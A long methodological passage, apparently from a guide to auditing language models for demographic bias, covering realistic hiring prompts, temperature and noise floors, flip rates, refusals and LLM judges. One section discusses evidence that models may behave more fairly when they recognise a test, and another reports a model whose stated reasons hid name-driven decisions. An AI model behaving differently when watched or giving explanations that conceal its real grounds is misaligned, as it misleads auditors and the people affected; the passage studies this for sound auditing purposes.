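Whether an audit finds bias can also depend on which output the auditor measures. *Before a Human Reads the Name* had five models estimate a salary, suggest ten jobs and write a short recommendation for the same résumés. Each model did this both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male versions received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 3%. The suggested jobs differed little, though men were suggested slightly more management jobs. The recommendations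 described women as warmer and less assertive, but this largely repeated wording that the researchers had put in the résumés, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men.

The same wording also affected the salaries. In a smaller test with identical descriptions for both sexes, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The job suggestions alone showed little sign of a gender gap, and someone who looked only at the recommendations might have mistaken repetition of the prompt's wording for a stereotype.

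The format sometimes makes little difference. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested models on anonymised résumés with subtle cultural cues. The models placed Chinese and white candidates highest and Indian and Malay candidates lowest, both when comparing candidates directly and when scoring and shortlisting them. This agreement makes it less likely that the format caused the gap, although the cues may have conveyed more than ethnicity.

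### Adding realistic details to a hiring prompt

Most of the prompts in these audits are short. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, gave the model an application and a sentence or two of instructions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether a fuller description of the employer would change the results. Karvonen and Marks used real IT résumés, varied the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

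With a simple prompt, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, adding a description of Meta increased the racial gap from 2 to 11 points.

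The effect depended on how details of the prompt were combined. With the description of Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, then returned when they were also told to be highly selective. The gaps stayed about as large when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

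In 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's group, none of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender. For one résumé, it recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, citing her technical background and leadership. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same record, and gave as one reason that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts still lacked a detailed job description, but the results limit what Vohra and Ravikiran's findings can establish. A model that shows no gap with a bare application may show one when a company adds its own instructions, so the auditor should test the company's full prompt.

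### Why clear-cut cases hide a gap

The realistic prompts also made the models more selective. Four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates in the simple setting, but between 40% and 83% in the realistic one. Selectivity matters because accepting or rejecting nearly everyone leaves little room for a gap between groups. If a model accepts 98% of applicants overall and the two groups are the same size, the gap can't exceed 4 points, even if everyone it rejects belongs to one group.

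If a group A name raises the log-odds of acceptance by 0.5 for every résumé, it changes the acceptance probability less for résumés whose probability is already near 0 or 1.

| Acceptance with group B name | Acceptance with group A name | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| 80% | 87% | 7 points |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |

For a small shift δ in the log-odds, the gap is approximately

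δ × p(1 − p)

where p is the acceptance rate. The expression p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and approaches zero at both ends.

The lower acceptance rate accounts for only part of Karvonen and Marks's result. Mistral's rate fell from 87% to 40%, which by this formula would widen a 2-point gap to about 4 points. The actual gap was 11 points, so the added details probably strengthened the preference as well. Very low acceptance rates also cause problems, so when Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the strictest instructions, the researchers relaxed them until it accepted 39%.

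An average acceptance rate near 50% doesn't mean that individual cases are borderline. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models shortlisted 56% of job applications, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black and white applicants was less than one point wide. With 600 independent decisions per group, the interval would have been about 11 points wide. This suggests that almost every application received the same decision under every name, with some always passing and others always failing. The result is good evidence that names didn't matter for those 12 applications, but weak evidence about closer calls.

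An auditor can check how close each decision is by running each base case several times without a group signal. If she wants to know how names affect close decisions, she needs enough cases where the model accepts the applicant, say, 20% to 80% of the time. She should report the results for these cases separately, because a company with mostly clear-cut applicants will see a smaller overall gap.

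*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* reports larger demographic differences in ambiguous calls than in clear ones. The models assigned each call one of five priority levels. In six scenarios, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation, violence was already under way. In the other nine, such as an abandoned bag or a person loitering, the right priority was less obvious. Changing a person's race, gender or religious appearance moved the priority up or down by an average of 0.015 levels in the violent scenarios and 0.207 in the others. All 34 results with a gap of at least half a level came from the ambiguous calls.

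The researchers introduce this division only in their results, after noting which scenarios had gaps near zero, so their very small p-value for the difference is not trustworthy. The explanation is still plausible, because all six scenarios with tiny gaps involve violence in progress and none of the others do. A stronger test would use new calls that other people had sorted by ambiguity beforehand.

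In ambiguous calls, the same signal could raise or lower the priority, depending on the situation. Signs that a person was Muslim raised it by 0.385 levels in English when the person had left a bag at a subway station, but lowered it by 0.233 when they were loitering near a monument. A few models caused most of that decrease. When a caller reported being followed home, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the priority by 0.220 levels. The average absolute gap for gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the gap for race was about half as large.

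### Can models tell that they are being tested?

A model may behave differently in an audit than in ordinary use. Developers train models to avoid discrimination, and descriptions of bias tests are common in the text that models learn from. If a prompt resembles such a test, the model may treat people equally in its response even if it treats them unequally elsewhere. Lukk offers this as one explanation for the equal splits in his transparent sets. He also offers the simpler explanation that equal treatment is the correct answer when two requests differ only in a name.

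*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that recognising a test can change a model's answers, though it studies bias from models' own values, not their treatment of demographic groups. Adding a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of a model evaluation greatly reduced the bias and made models more likely to mention being evaluated. Without the sentence, most models gave little or no sign of having noticed. The sentence may also have worked as an instruction to be careful, and the result does not show how often models recognise a test unprompted.

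A prompt can have a similar effect without any awareness on the model's part. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models to complete sentences and answer questions about people with features such as a moustache or long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test question, the models used "he" less and "they" more. Similar changes to two published bias tests altered their results and sometimes reversed them. Gao and Kreiss point out that models could simply have learned that people write about gender differently in such contexts. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" also changes the question, which makes the shift harder to interpret.

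Vohra and Ravikiran tried to measure recognition by showing each model one of its earlier prompts in a new conversation and asking what the prompt was for. In one version, the model chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias". In the other, it answered in its own words.

| Ranking prompt | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Volunteered it |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, different races | 100% | 89% |
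| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, same race and sex | 74% | 5% |

The third row describes the disguised audit. Models choosing from the list usually picked "fairness test", but they picked it just as often for the prompts in the last row, which compared no demographic groups, so the list probably suggested the answer. The open question can undercount suspicion, because a model might suspect a fairness test but describe the task in some other way. The true rate may lie anywhere between the two results, and neither question shows whether the model suspected a test while it was ranking the applicants.

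In both kinds of prompt in the first two rows, models tied the applications every time and usually called the prompt a fairness test. The ties in transparent sets are therefore hard to interpret, because models may have tied the candidates after recognising a test or because the applications were equally good. An auditor could separate these explanations by adding a sentence to half of the disguised prompts saying that they are a fairness test. If the group gap is smaller in that half, a model's belief that it is being tested can affect the result, and the gap in the other half is the better guide to ordinary use.

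## Repeated draws, decoding settings and the noise floor

A model may answer the same prompt differently the second time, even when nothing in the prompt suggests a test. How often this happens depends partly on the decoding settings, which control how the software turns the model's probabilities into words. An auditor who doesn't measure this variation can mistake it for bias. She can also dismiss a real bias because it changes answers no more often than chance does.

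### What temperature does

Before the software samples a word, it can sharpen or flatten the model's probabilities. The setting for this is the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a one-word answer that can only be yes or no, the probability of yes becomes

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

where p is its probability at temperature 1. If p is 60%, a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 69% and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 55%. As T approaches 0, the likelier answer takes all the probability. At temperature 0, the software simply picks the most probable token every time.

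This setting appeals to auditors because it seems to remove chance from the experiment, but it also hides how close each decision was. The table shows three invented résumés.

| Résumé | Yes with group A name | Yes with group B name | Gap at temperature 1 | Gap at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 0 points |
| Borderline | 52% | 48% | 4 points | 100 points |
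| Weak | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 0 points |

At temperature 0, a name changes the answer only if it moves the probability of yes across 50%. The strong résumé passes and the weak one fails under either name, so their large gaps fall to zero. The borderline résumé passes under one name and fails under the other, so its small gap grows to 100 points. The average gap over all three résumés is 21 points at temperature 1 and 33 points at temperature 0. Without the borderline résumé, it would be 30 points at temperature 1 and zero at temperature 0.

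If the company uses temperature 0, these jumps occur in its actual decisions, and the auditor should measure them. If the company samples at temperature 1, an audit at temperature 0 tests a decision rule the company doesn't use.

The mismatch can be worse when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose the most likely line of reasoning has a 30% chance and ends in a no, while the other 70% is spread over many lines of reasoning that end in a yes. The answer is then yes in about 70% of draws at temperature 1, but it may be no every time at temperature 0.

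### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

Models hosted on a provider's servers can still give varying outputs at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), published by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

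Thinking Machines attributes the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt to the way servers group requests. A server processes prompts from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. An auditor's results can therefore change with the number of other people using the service, even when the prompt stays the same. Another common explanation is that a graphics processor's many cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, but when the company multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on one processor, the results were identical.

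These rounding differences are tiny and usually have no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the response then depends on that choice.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on simulated medical decisions. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b five times per patient through a hosted service at temperature 0, and 22 of 960 pairs of decisions (2.3%) differed. They also ran four small models on their own laptop at temperature 0. Three made the same decisions every time, but 2.7% of pairs differed for the fourth, Phi-3 Mini, and the researchers could not explain why.

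Engineers can prevent the batching problem with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this makes the model run more slowly. An auditor of a hosted model can't install that software, so she has to measure the variation that remains.

### Reading the probabilities directly

Sometimes the auditor does not need to sample. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read the probability of every possible next token, and some hosted services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. If the model has to answer in one word, the auditor can then read the probability of a yes from a single response.

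Reading the probability of an answer directly is far more precise than counting sampled answers. Suppose a change of name raises the chance of a yes on one résumé from 50% to 51%. An auditor would need 20,000 draws for each name to measure that gap by sampling with a standard error of half a percentage point. She could instead read the two probabilities from two responses, one for each name.

The auditor has to add up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and any other token that means the same thing. Some of the probability may belong to tokens that begin a refusal or an introductory phrase, and if the service returns only the top few tokens, part of the total will be unknown. She also has to make sure the probabilities match the company's temperature setting, and may need the formula above to convert them.

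Reading the probability of an answer directly fails when a model reasons before it answers. Once the model has written that a candidate lacks experience, the probability of a no may be close to 100%. That figure shows only that the answer follows from the reasoning, but the candidate's name may have influenced the reasoning. To capture that influence, the auditor would have to average over many samples of reasoning, so she may as well count the final answers.

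Probabilities can also reveal shifts that seldom change the final answer, as in Yang and colleagues' test with biographies, so an auditor who can measure both probabilities and final answers should report both.

### Collecting the draws

An auditor testing a particular product should copy its settings, including the temperature, system prompt, limit on response length and amount of reasoning. If the company leaves a setting at the provider's default, the auditor should too. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used the defaults for all twelve of their models, partly because temperature affects models differently, so giving them all the same temperature would not make them equally random.

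Each draw needs a fresh conversation, and the auditor should shuffle the prompts for all groups together before sending any. If she ran group A in the morning and group B at night, a change in server load could look like a group difference. So could an update to the model, which providers sometimes make without changing the model's name.

Shuffling protects the comparison, but the auditor still needs a record of what she tested. For every request, she should save the time, the exact model version and any identifier the service returns for its configuration. In the gpt-oss-20b test, the service returned 48 different identifiers over 400 requests.

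If a service supports seeds, the auditor can use them to reduce noise. A seed is a number that determines which random numbers the software draws. For a one-word answer, the software can draw a number between 0 and 1 and answer yes if it falls below the probability of yes. Suppose that probability is 50% with a group A name and 60% with a group B name. If both prompts use the same seed, they get the same random number, and the answers differ only when it falls between 0.5 and 0.6. That happens 10% of the time, always in favour of group B. With independent random numbers, the answers would differ 50% of the time, sometimes in favour of group A.

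The auditor needs a new seed for each pair, because reusing one seed throughout would repeat a single draw. Pairing also helps less with long responses, because once two responses differ by a word, the same random numbers no longer apply to the same choices. Batching on a hosted service can also undermine the match, so the auditor should first check that a repeated seed reproduces the same answer.

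Finally, the auditor should keep every raw response, including refusals, errors and retries. When one of the models run on a laptop in the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues returned an unreadable answer, their software resent the prompt at a temperature of 0.2. It didn't log these retries in the main runs, so nobody knows how many answers in those runs came from a different setting.

### Deriving the noise floor

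The noise floor is the rate at which an outcome changes when the auditor runs the identical prompt again. Suppose a model says yes with probability p. Two independent draws differ if the answers are yes then no, with probability p(1 − p), or no then yes, with the same probability. The noise floor for that prompt is therefore

2p(1 − p)

If a model answers yes to a prompt with probability p, two independent draws disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9 and about 2% when p is 0.99. The auditor estimates this rate by counting the pairs of draws that disagree. Ten draws make 45 pairs, and if seven answers are yes and three are no, 21 of those pairs (47%) disagree. She then averages this share over all the base cases.

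A flip rate compares draws from two different prompts. If the model says yes with probability p under one name and q under another, the chance that the two answers differ is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Bellibatlu and colleagues rearrange this as

flip rate = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The first part is the average of the two noise floors, and the second is the square of the name's effect. If the name makes no difference, p equals q and the flip rate equals the floor. If the name matters, squaring makes its contribution very small. A shift of 10 percentage points adds one point to the flip rate, and a shift of 3 points adds less than a tenth of a point.

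| Yes with group A name | Yes with group B name | Floor, group A | Floor, group B | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 48% | 42% | 46% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the second row, the model favours group B by 10 points. The average floor is 49% and the squared effect adds one point, so the flip rate is 50%, the same as group A's floor. An auditor who re-ran only the group A prompts would see no sign of bias. In the third row, the bias is again 10 points, but the flip rate is lower than group A's floor.

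The last row is the most extreme. When the model accepts half the time under one name, the flip rate is 50% whatever the acceptance rate under the other, even if the model accepts every applicant with a group B name.

A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is therefore not evidence of fairness. Measuring the floor under both names gives the right baseline, but small effects are still hard to detect. In the second row, the flip rate exceeds that baseline by one percentage point. With 300 résumés and one draw per name, the standard error of a flip rate near 50% is about 2.9 percentage points, so that difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

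### Counting the direction of the flips

The same 300 résumés can reveal the bias if the auditor records which way each answer changed. With pass probabilities of 50% for group A and 60% for group B, she should expect about 90 résumés to pass only with the group B name and 60 to pass only with the group A name. If the name made no difference, each of these 150 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 90 to 60 would occur only about 2% of the time.

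McNemar's test ignores the résumés that get the same answer under both names and checks whether the remaining flips go more often in one direction than the other. It needs only one draw per name for each résumé, as long as the résumés are independent cases. It doesn't require a separate estimate of the noise floor, because chance flips cancel out on average.

Bellibatlu and colleagues checked how well the test works by simulating audits with 16 to 300 patients, using probabilities from their own measurements. The table shows how often the test result was significant at the usual 5% threshold.

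| True effect on the chance of a yes | 50 patients | 100 patients | 300 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Up 10 points for everyone | 14.6% | 44.2% | 94.4% |
| Up 10 points for half, down 10 for the rest | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.2% |

With 300 patients, the test nearly always detected an effect in one direction. It almost never detected effects of the same size in opposite directions, because they cancelled out, as they do in an average signed gap.

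To find effects that run in opposite directions across cases, the auditor has to draw several answers for each case under both names. She can then estimate each case's gap separately. She can also estimate the average squared gap by subtracting the average of the two names' noise floors from the flip rate. This can detect opposing effects because squared gaps don't cancel when averaged, but it takes a lot of data when the effects are small.

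### How often a simulated clinician changes its decision

Bellibatlu and colleagues took their measurements with FairMedAgent, software in which a language model handles a patient's hospital visit. The model judges how urgent the case is, orders tests, receives fixed results, decides whether to admit the patient, prescribes treatment and writes up the visit. The researchers reduced its choices to six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move the patient to intensive care.

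One study ran each of 16 invented patient cases through its models ten times with every detail unchanged, including the line giving the patient's race, sex and insurance. The main model, which the software running it identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 374 of 4,320 pairs of repeats, a noise floor of 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

The floor varied widely around this average, from 2.2% for intensive care to 14.2% for admission and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The researchers gave the model no criteria for that last action, so some of the disagreement may come from a vague question. All of the noise came from 21 of the 96 combinations of patient and action, and the other 75 had the same result in all ten runs.

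An auditor needs a separate noise floor for each outcome, because the same set of responses can be stable on one measure and noisy on another. Haase and colleagues asked their models for new uses for a plastic bottle, running each prompt 100 times. Differences between runs of the same prompt on the same model accounted for 11% of the total variance in how original the ideas were, but 34% of the variance in how many ideas there were.

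Stable totals across runs don't guarantee a low noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a medical audit by Omar and colleagues (2025), which re-ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. But a model could recommend admission for half of all patients on every run and still choose a different half each time.

The next table compares models. Majority voting means running the same case five times and keeping the most common answer. The majority-voting column shows how often two such votes disagreed.

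| Model | One draw, ordinary sampling | Majority of five | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 5.3% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b (hosted) | 10.0% | not tested | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 15.2% | 2.7% |

The figures for gpt-oss-20b and the temperature-0 figure for Phi-3 Mini use only the 15 patients with complete data. Across the six models in the main comparison, which excluded gpt-oss-20b, the noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Model size doesn't explain this range, since Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini are about the same size but are at opposite ends of it.

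Each model ran at its own default settings, which may explain part of the difference between their noise floors. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't use one model's noise floor for another. She also can't estimate it reliably from a handful of cases. An earlier run with only four patients had put the main model's floor at 13.6%.

### What voting and temperature 0 remove

Majority voting removed 39% of the main model's noise floor (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). It works well when a model leans strongly one way. If the chance of a yes is 90%, two single draws disagree 18% of the time, but two majority votes disagree less than 2% of the time. If the chance is exactly 50%, voting doesn't help, because two majority votes disagree half the time, just as two single draws do. Close decisions therefore account for much of the noise that remains.

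Voting also changes the bias the auditor measures. If one name gives a 50% chance of a yes and another gives 60%, majority voting widens the gap from 10 points to 18. If the chances are 10% and 20%, it narrows the gap from 10 points to 5. An auditor should use majority votes as the outcome only if the company also uses them.

Temperature 0 removed more of the noise wherever the researchers tested it, including 76% for gpt-oss-20b and 89% for Phi-3 Mini. They could not test it on the two Claude models because the software they used to run those models did not let them set the temperature.

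A small pilot in the same study shows how easily noise can be mistaken for bias. The researchers changed the descriptions of four patients and made one draw for each version. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original description changed 5 of 24.

Even this comparison was flawed. The model had declined one of the original requests, and the researchers had resent it with a note that the patients were invented. The prescribing prompts therefore differed in more than the patient's description, and the supposedly identical re-run differed at that step. The researchers drew no conclusion about bias from the pilot, which was also far too small to support one.

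### An audit of call-centre grading

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, compared flip rates with a noise floor on real data. They had 18 models grade call-centre workers from 3,000 transcripts by answering questions such as whether the worker had resolved the customer's problem. They then changed the worker's identity, background information and style of speech in 13 ways that should not affect the grade. They also ran the original transcripts several times to measure the noise.

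| Model | Average flip rate | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |

The researchers conclude that the models responded systematically to the changes, because every flip rate exceeded its noise floor. This is convincing for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose answers never changed when the transcript stayed the same, so the edits must have caused nearly all of its flips. But that doesn't show that the workers' identity was responsible, since a harmless paraphrase might have flipped as many answers.

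The averages also combine very different edits. Across the models, adding notes from earlier coaching sessions flipped an average of 16.4% of answers, changing the worker's gender flipped 6.8%, and changing only a name to suggest another ethnicity flipped 6.0%.

DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because its answers changed 9% of the time on identical transcripts, even though the researchers list a temperature of 0 for every model outside the GPT-5 family. Small rounding differences may be the cause, since the model reasons at length before it answers and each step gives them another chance to alter the outcome, but the study didn't test this explanation.

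The flip rate exceeds the floor by 1.88 points, which could reflect either a small or a large effect. If the edited transcripts had the same 9% floor as the originals, this excess would imply a typical shift of about 14 points in the probability of a given answer. But the researchers measured the floor only on the originals. If the edits raised every answer's chance of being a yes from 5% to 7%, the excess would be about the same.

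Re-running the edited transcripts as well would help separate these possibilities. To find out who benefits, an auditor would also have to count how many grades changed from pass to fail, and how many from fail to pass, when a man's name replaced a woman's.

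## Turning responses into outcomes

The auditor has to convert each saved response into an outcome before she can compare groups. The outcome might be a yes or no, a rating, a rank, a sum of money or a score for a piece of writing. Every conversion discards some information, and if it discards more for one group than for the other, it can create a gap between them or hide one.

### What each kind of outcome loses

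| Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Doesn't show how close the decision was |
| Rating | Misses differences smaller than one step, or beyond the ends of the scale |
| Ranking | Doesn't show how far apart the candidates are |
| Money | A few extreme amounts can dominate the average |
| Free text | Someone or something has to score it |

When models give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, they use few of the available values, so the ratings are less informative than they look. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) had three current models mark pieces of writing from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. All 10,944 marks fell between 2.5 and 6.8, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a 3.5, 4.5 or 5.8 in 76% of its replies. An average gap of 0.1 points therefore rarely means that every mark moved by 0.1. It could mean that a tenth of the marks jumped from 3.5 to 4.5, which matters a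 great deal to a candidate near the pass mark.

Ratings can also cluster at the top of the scale. If a model gives almost every applicant 5 out of 5, the ratings can't show a preference among them. Popov avoided this by choosing texts he considered not very good. An auditor can check for the problem by running her base cases without a signal, and can add weaker cases if most of the ratings are at the top.

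Even when ratings are well spread, comparing their averages may not show who gets the job. Suppose a model gives every group B applicant a 3. In group A, 20% get a 2, 60% get a 3 and 20% get a 4. Both averages are 3, but a company that interviews only applicants rated 4 or above will interview 20% of group A and nobody from group B. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested ten models on two tasks that involved allocating limited resources, and found that common measures based on average gaps did not reliably capture the disparities in who was selected. If the company uses a cut-off, the auditor should apply the same cut-off to her ratings and report the gap in selection rates as well as the gap in averages.

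Rankings avoid the problem of unused values, but they force the model to separate candidates it might have tied. They also let one candidate move up only if another moves down. If a model puts the group A candidate first in 55% of pairs, that candidate's average place is 1.45 and the other's is 1.55. This gap of 0.10 places could reflect a tiny or a large preference, because a ranking records only the order.

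When the outcome is an amount of money, the most common problem is misreading the answer. A model might recommend "$45 an hour" in one response and "$93,600 a year" in another, which are the same pay for a full-time job. If the auditor's software records the first as a salary of $45, one such error in a hundred responses lowers the group's average by about $936. If the model quotes hourly pay more often for one group, the error will look like a pay gap. The auditor can catch this by inspecting the largest and smallest amounts in each group.

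### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some responses contain no outcome. The model may decline the task, ask for more information or write "Yes, but only if the references check out". Many auditors delete these responses, which is safe only if deletion affects both groups in the same way.

How an auditor defines a refusal can change the result. Haq and Saldías asked models to respond to unfinished sentences taken from Wikipedia. One model, Gemma 3 12B, failed to do so 1,743 times, but only 38 of those replies were explicit refusals, and the rest were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt. Users who said they were white received the most explicit refusals (15), while users who said they were Black received by far the most evasions (630). An auditor who counted only explicit refusals could have concluded that the model was least helpful to white users.

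Haq and Saldías count evasions as refusals because the user gets no answer either way. This is reasonable, although some evasions may have been confusion, since an unfinished sentence looks like a prompt with something missing. They searched for set phrases to find the refusals, then checked 504 responses by hand. The search had flagged no answers as refusals and missed only two or three refusals. An auditor should run the same check separately for each group, because a phrase list can be less accurate for one group's responses than for another's.

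Refusing to answer a group's medical questions harms the group, but refusing to produce abuse about it protects it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts responses to harmful requests into compliance, partial refusal and refusal. Among religious groups, every model tested refused most often for Jews and Muslims.

The table shows how deletion can mislead. Each invented model receives 1,000 prompts per group.

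| | Yes | No | Refused | Yes, as share of answers | Yes, as share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, group A | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Model 1, group B | 500 | 300 | 200 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Model 2, group A | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Model 2, group B | 480 | 320 | 200 | 60% | 48% |

Model 1 approves applicants from both groups at the same rate, but sometimes refuses to answer where it would otherwise have rejected a group B applicant. If the auditor deletes the refusals, she will find a 12.5-point advantage for group B. Model 2 refuses to answer for good and bad group B applicants alike. Deleting its refusals makes the two groups look equal, although its approval rate is 12 points lower for group B.

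The simplest remedy is to report each group's refusal rate next to the gap. Here, readers would see from the rates of 0% and 20% that there is a problem. The auditor should also count each refusal as an outcome, based on what the company does with it. If the company's software discards an application when the model refuses, the refusal counts as a rejection. If the software passes the application to a recruiter, the auditor can report three rates per group (yes, no and referred) without guessing what the recruiter will decide.

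Sometimes she wants to know what the gap would have been if the model had always answered. She can't observe this, but she can calculate its limits. Let y be the number of yes answers in a group, r the number of refusals and n the number of prompts. The gap in favour of group A is smallest if every refused group A prompt would have been a no and every refused group B prompt a yes:

lowest gap = y(A)/n(A) − [y(B) + r(B)]/n(B)

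The opposite assumption gives the largest gap:

highest gap = [y(A) + r(A)]/n(A) − y(B)/n(B)

For model 2, the limits are −8 and +12 points, so we can't tell which group the model would have favoured. For model 1, they are −20 and 0, which rules out an advantage for group A in these responses. The distance between the limits always equals the sum of the two groups' refusal rates. Even if both groups have the same 4% refusal rate, the limits are 8 points apart, because the model may have refused different kinds of applicant in each group.

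If a technical failure, such as a dropped connection, prevents the model from responding, the auditor can resend the prompt without affecting the comparison. But resending it after a refusal replaces one outcome with another, so she should do that only if the company's software does too.

### A second model as judge

Cover letters, stories and advice contain no number to extract. People can score a few hundred texts, but an audit may produce many thousands, so auditors often use a second language model, known as a judge, to score them.

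In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT, which can remember a user's name between chats, answered people differently depending on their names. They drew on 1.1 million real opening messages, covering 66 tasks such as writing a résumé, and used six models to generate new answers as if the user had a particular name. GPT-4o acted as the judge, comparing two answers to the same message and deciding whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype.

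At first, the researchers told the judge which answer had gone to a man and which to a woman, and it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the labels, it often did so again, contradicting its first judgment. They got better results by hiding the groups and asking the judge which answer, if either, would stereotypically go to a woman.

Random variation can still produce a stereotype. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the name, a quarter of random pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering. Another quarter will do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculated a net rate:

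net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

In this example, the net rate is zero. In the real data for GPT-4o mini, reversed gender stereotypes were about a tenth as common as the usual kind, so chance explains few of the cases the judge flagged. The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in random chats. It was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. These rates were about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in a profile written by the user.

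The researchers then compared the judge with human raters.

| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The judge mostly found fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender. Given these correlations, this difference may partly reflect the limits of what the judge could detect, especially for Hispanic names. Another judge, Llama 3.1 405B, reached a correlation of 0.69 for Hispanic names but did slightly worse than GPT-4o on gender, so the best judge may depend on the comparison.

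Later researchers have questioned how well a name added to a prompt represents a real user. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), people pasted 13 set questions into their own ChatGPT accounts and checked whether the chatbot knew their name. This method captures whatever the chatbot has stored about them, but it is not a controlled experiment, because two people's accounts differ in much more than race or gender. Tonneau and colleagues also found that different signals of a user's identity can lead to inconsistent conclusions about bias, so the low rates that Eloundou and colleagues found for names may not hold for other signals.

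### Checking the judge for bias

A name may affect a judge's scores just as it might affect the audited model's responses. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference in scores between texts that differ only in surface details irrelevant to their meaning, such as the author's stated identity.

Popov tested for this directly by giving the judges four texts he had written, each under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Chen". Each judge marked every combination 152 times. On average, Gemini 4 Argon marked the texts labelled "Chen" only 0.05 points lower than those labelled "Sergey". But it marked "Chen" 0.24 points higher on an exam answer and 0.35 points lower on a book extract. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the biggest difference between two filenames on the same text was 0.85 points.

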